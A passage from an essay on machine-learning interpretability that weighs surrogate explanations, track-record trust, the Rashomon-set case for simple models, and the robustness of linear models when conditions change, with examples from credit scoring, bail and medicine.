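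Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that scientists distort things on purpose and asks how to separate idealisation from deception. One reasonable test is whether the conclusion would still hold after the distortion is corrected. Adding the attraction between molecules hardly changes the predicted pressure of a gas in an ordinary room. Adding race to the third surrogate leaves most predictions about defendants unchanged, but it reverses the conclusion that the classifier ignores race. By this test, the surrogate is an acceptable idealisation when used to make those predictions, but deceptive when used to show whether the classifier ignores race.

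This test doesn't require knowing what the company intended, but it doesn't detect omissions. The bank that mentioned income but not the postcode distorted nothing. For explanations like that, the reader needs to know what the company left out.

Some philosophers would object that only the true parts of an idealised model help anyone understand, while the false parts merely make it convenient. Even if they are right, a surrogate can be useful when the conclusion depends only on its true parts. The reader would still need evidence about the network to know which parts are true.

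### Relying on a track record

Reliabilists think people can justifiably trust a system without understanding it. The philosopher Juan Durán and his co-authors defend a version of this view for computer models, in which a result is justified if the process that produced it reliably gives correct results. They look for evidence of reliability in validation, past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Doctors recommended aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen that it was effective.

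This is close to what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which is trust in the evaluation. The test cases must have correct labels and resemble future cases, and passing must show that the model can keep the contract in question. The bail classifier would have scored 83% on an accuracy test, which would have revealed nothing about its use of race. Reliabilists can reply that the auditor should then test for the use of race by changing the race in the input and running the classifier again.

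Trust is harder to justify for a use that nobody has tried. The pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk had a good record of predicting deaths. But a hospital would have had to withhold treatment from some of those patients to build a record of the model's use in deciding whom to treat first. A doctor who can read the model might notice the strange result for asthma before anyone is harmed. Testing also provides little evidence about failures too rare to appear in the sample.

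The most common contract is that the model will usually be right on cases like those tested, and a track record is better evidence for this than a surrogate is. Reading the model becomes more valuable when the conditions or the use are about to change, or when the contract concerns the reasons for a decision.

### Why simple models often do as well

If the bank deploys the short formula itself, it doesn't have to check whether conclusions about the formula also hold for a network. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always trying this for high-stakes decisions, and says they probably never require a black box. However, the formula may be less accurate than the network.

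Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr argue that a complex model often isn't needed. Their argument relies on the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

Suppose a bank's credit score multiplies income by a number a, and the model's error is lowest when a is 2.37. Any other value raises the error by (a − 2.37)². If the bank will accept an increase of 0.16, a can be anything from 1.97 to 2.77, which includes the round number 2. If it will accept only 0.01, a must be between 2.27 and 2.47, a range that contains no whole number.

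Noisy outcomes tend to widen the range of acceptable models. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later illness or divorce, which application forms don't record, so many different scoring rules fit the data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest a quick check. If several very different methods achieve about the same accuracy on a dataset, a simple model probably exists, though finding it can take a long search.

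Evidence from tables of meaningful facts about people often fits this argument. Besides the results on reoffending that Dubova and colleagues describe, a review of clinical prediction studies found that machine learning did not consistently outperform logistic regression. But Eshbaugh's network predicted medical insurance costs better than a linear model did, so the type of data doesn't settle the matter. (A short formula with a curve or two might have done better than the straight line.)

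### When conditions change

A simple model can be more accurate than a complex one in a new setting. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a special case. For example, a linear model and a network might be trained at the same hospital. The network starts from the linear model's prediction, then adds 10 points to the predicted risk of some patients and subtracts 10 from that of others.

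Suppose the right correction at a second hospital is only 3 points, in the same directions. The linear model makes no correction and is wrong by 3, while the network applies its 10-point correction and is wrong by 7. If the right correction is 8 points, the linear model is wrong by 8 and the network by 2. The two do equally well when exactly half the correction carries over. With limited data, the network also tends to make larger estimation errors, which can further favour the linear model.

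The proof assumes that the linear part stays the same and that both hospitals have the same mix of patients. Lin and colleagues stress that a linear relationship can also be specific to one hospital, and that a curve that holds everywhere belongs in the model. Their result is theoretical and doesn't show how often real networks do worse for this reason. They recommend comparing the models on data from entire hospitals or years kept out of training, because a random split of one hospital's records can't show which patterns will hold in other hospitals or years.

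The size of the loss in accuracy matters too. If a bank decides on 100,000 applications a year and the short formula is half a percentage point less accurate, the formula makes 500 more mistakes a year. The bank has to weigh those against the mistakes and unfair rules that people might catch by reading the formula. People may catch fewer than the bank hopes, since participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments often failed to correct the mistakes of a two-input model even when they could see how it worked.

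### When no short model comes close

For photographs, speech, translation and games such as chess, nobody has found a short formula over the raw inputs that performs nearly as well as the best networks. A photograph contains millions of numbers, and no single one represents an irregular edge. Rudin's alternative can still apply to part of the problem. A clinic could use a network to measure the size and outline of a mole, and a short published rule to turn those measurements into a decision. Doctors could check the measurements against the picture, although the network itself would remain opaque.

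If that reduces accuracy too much, the clinic has to rely mainly on testing, but a surrogate can still help it choose what to test. For example, a surrogate fitted near one photograph might give a large weight to the area containing a ruler. The clinic can digitally remove the ruler from a few hundred pictures and run the network again. If the predicted risk falls, the clinic knows that the network was using the ruler, even if the surrogate approximates the network poorly.
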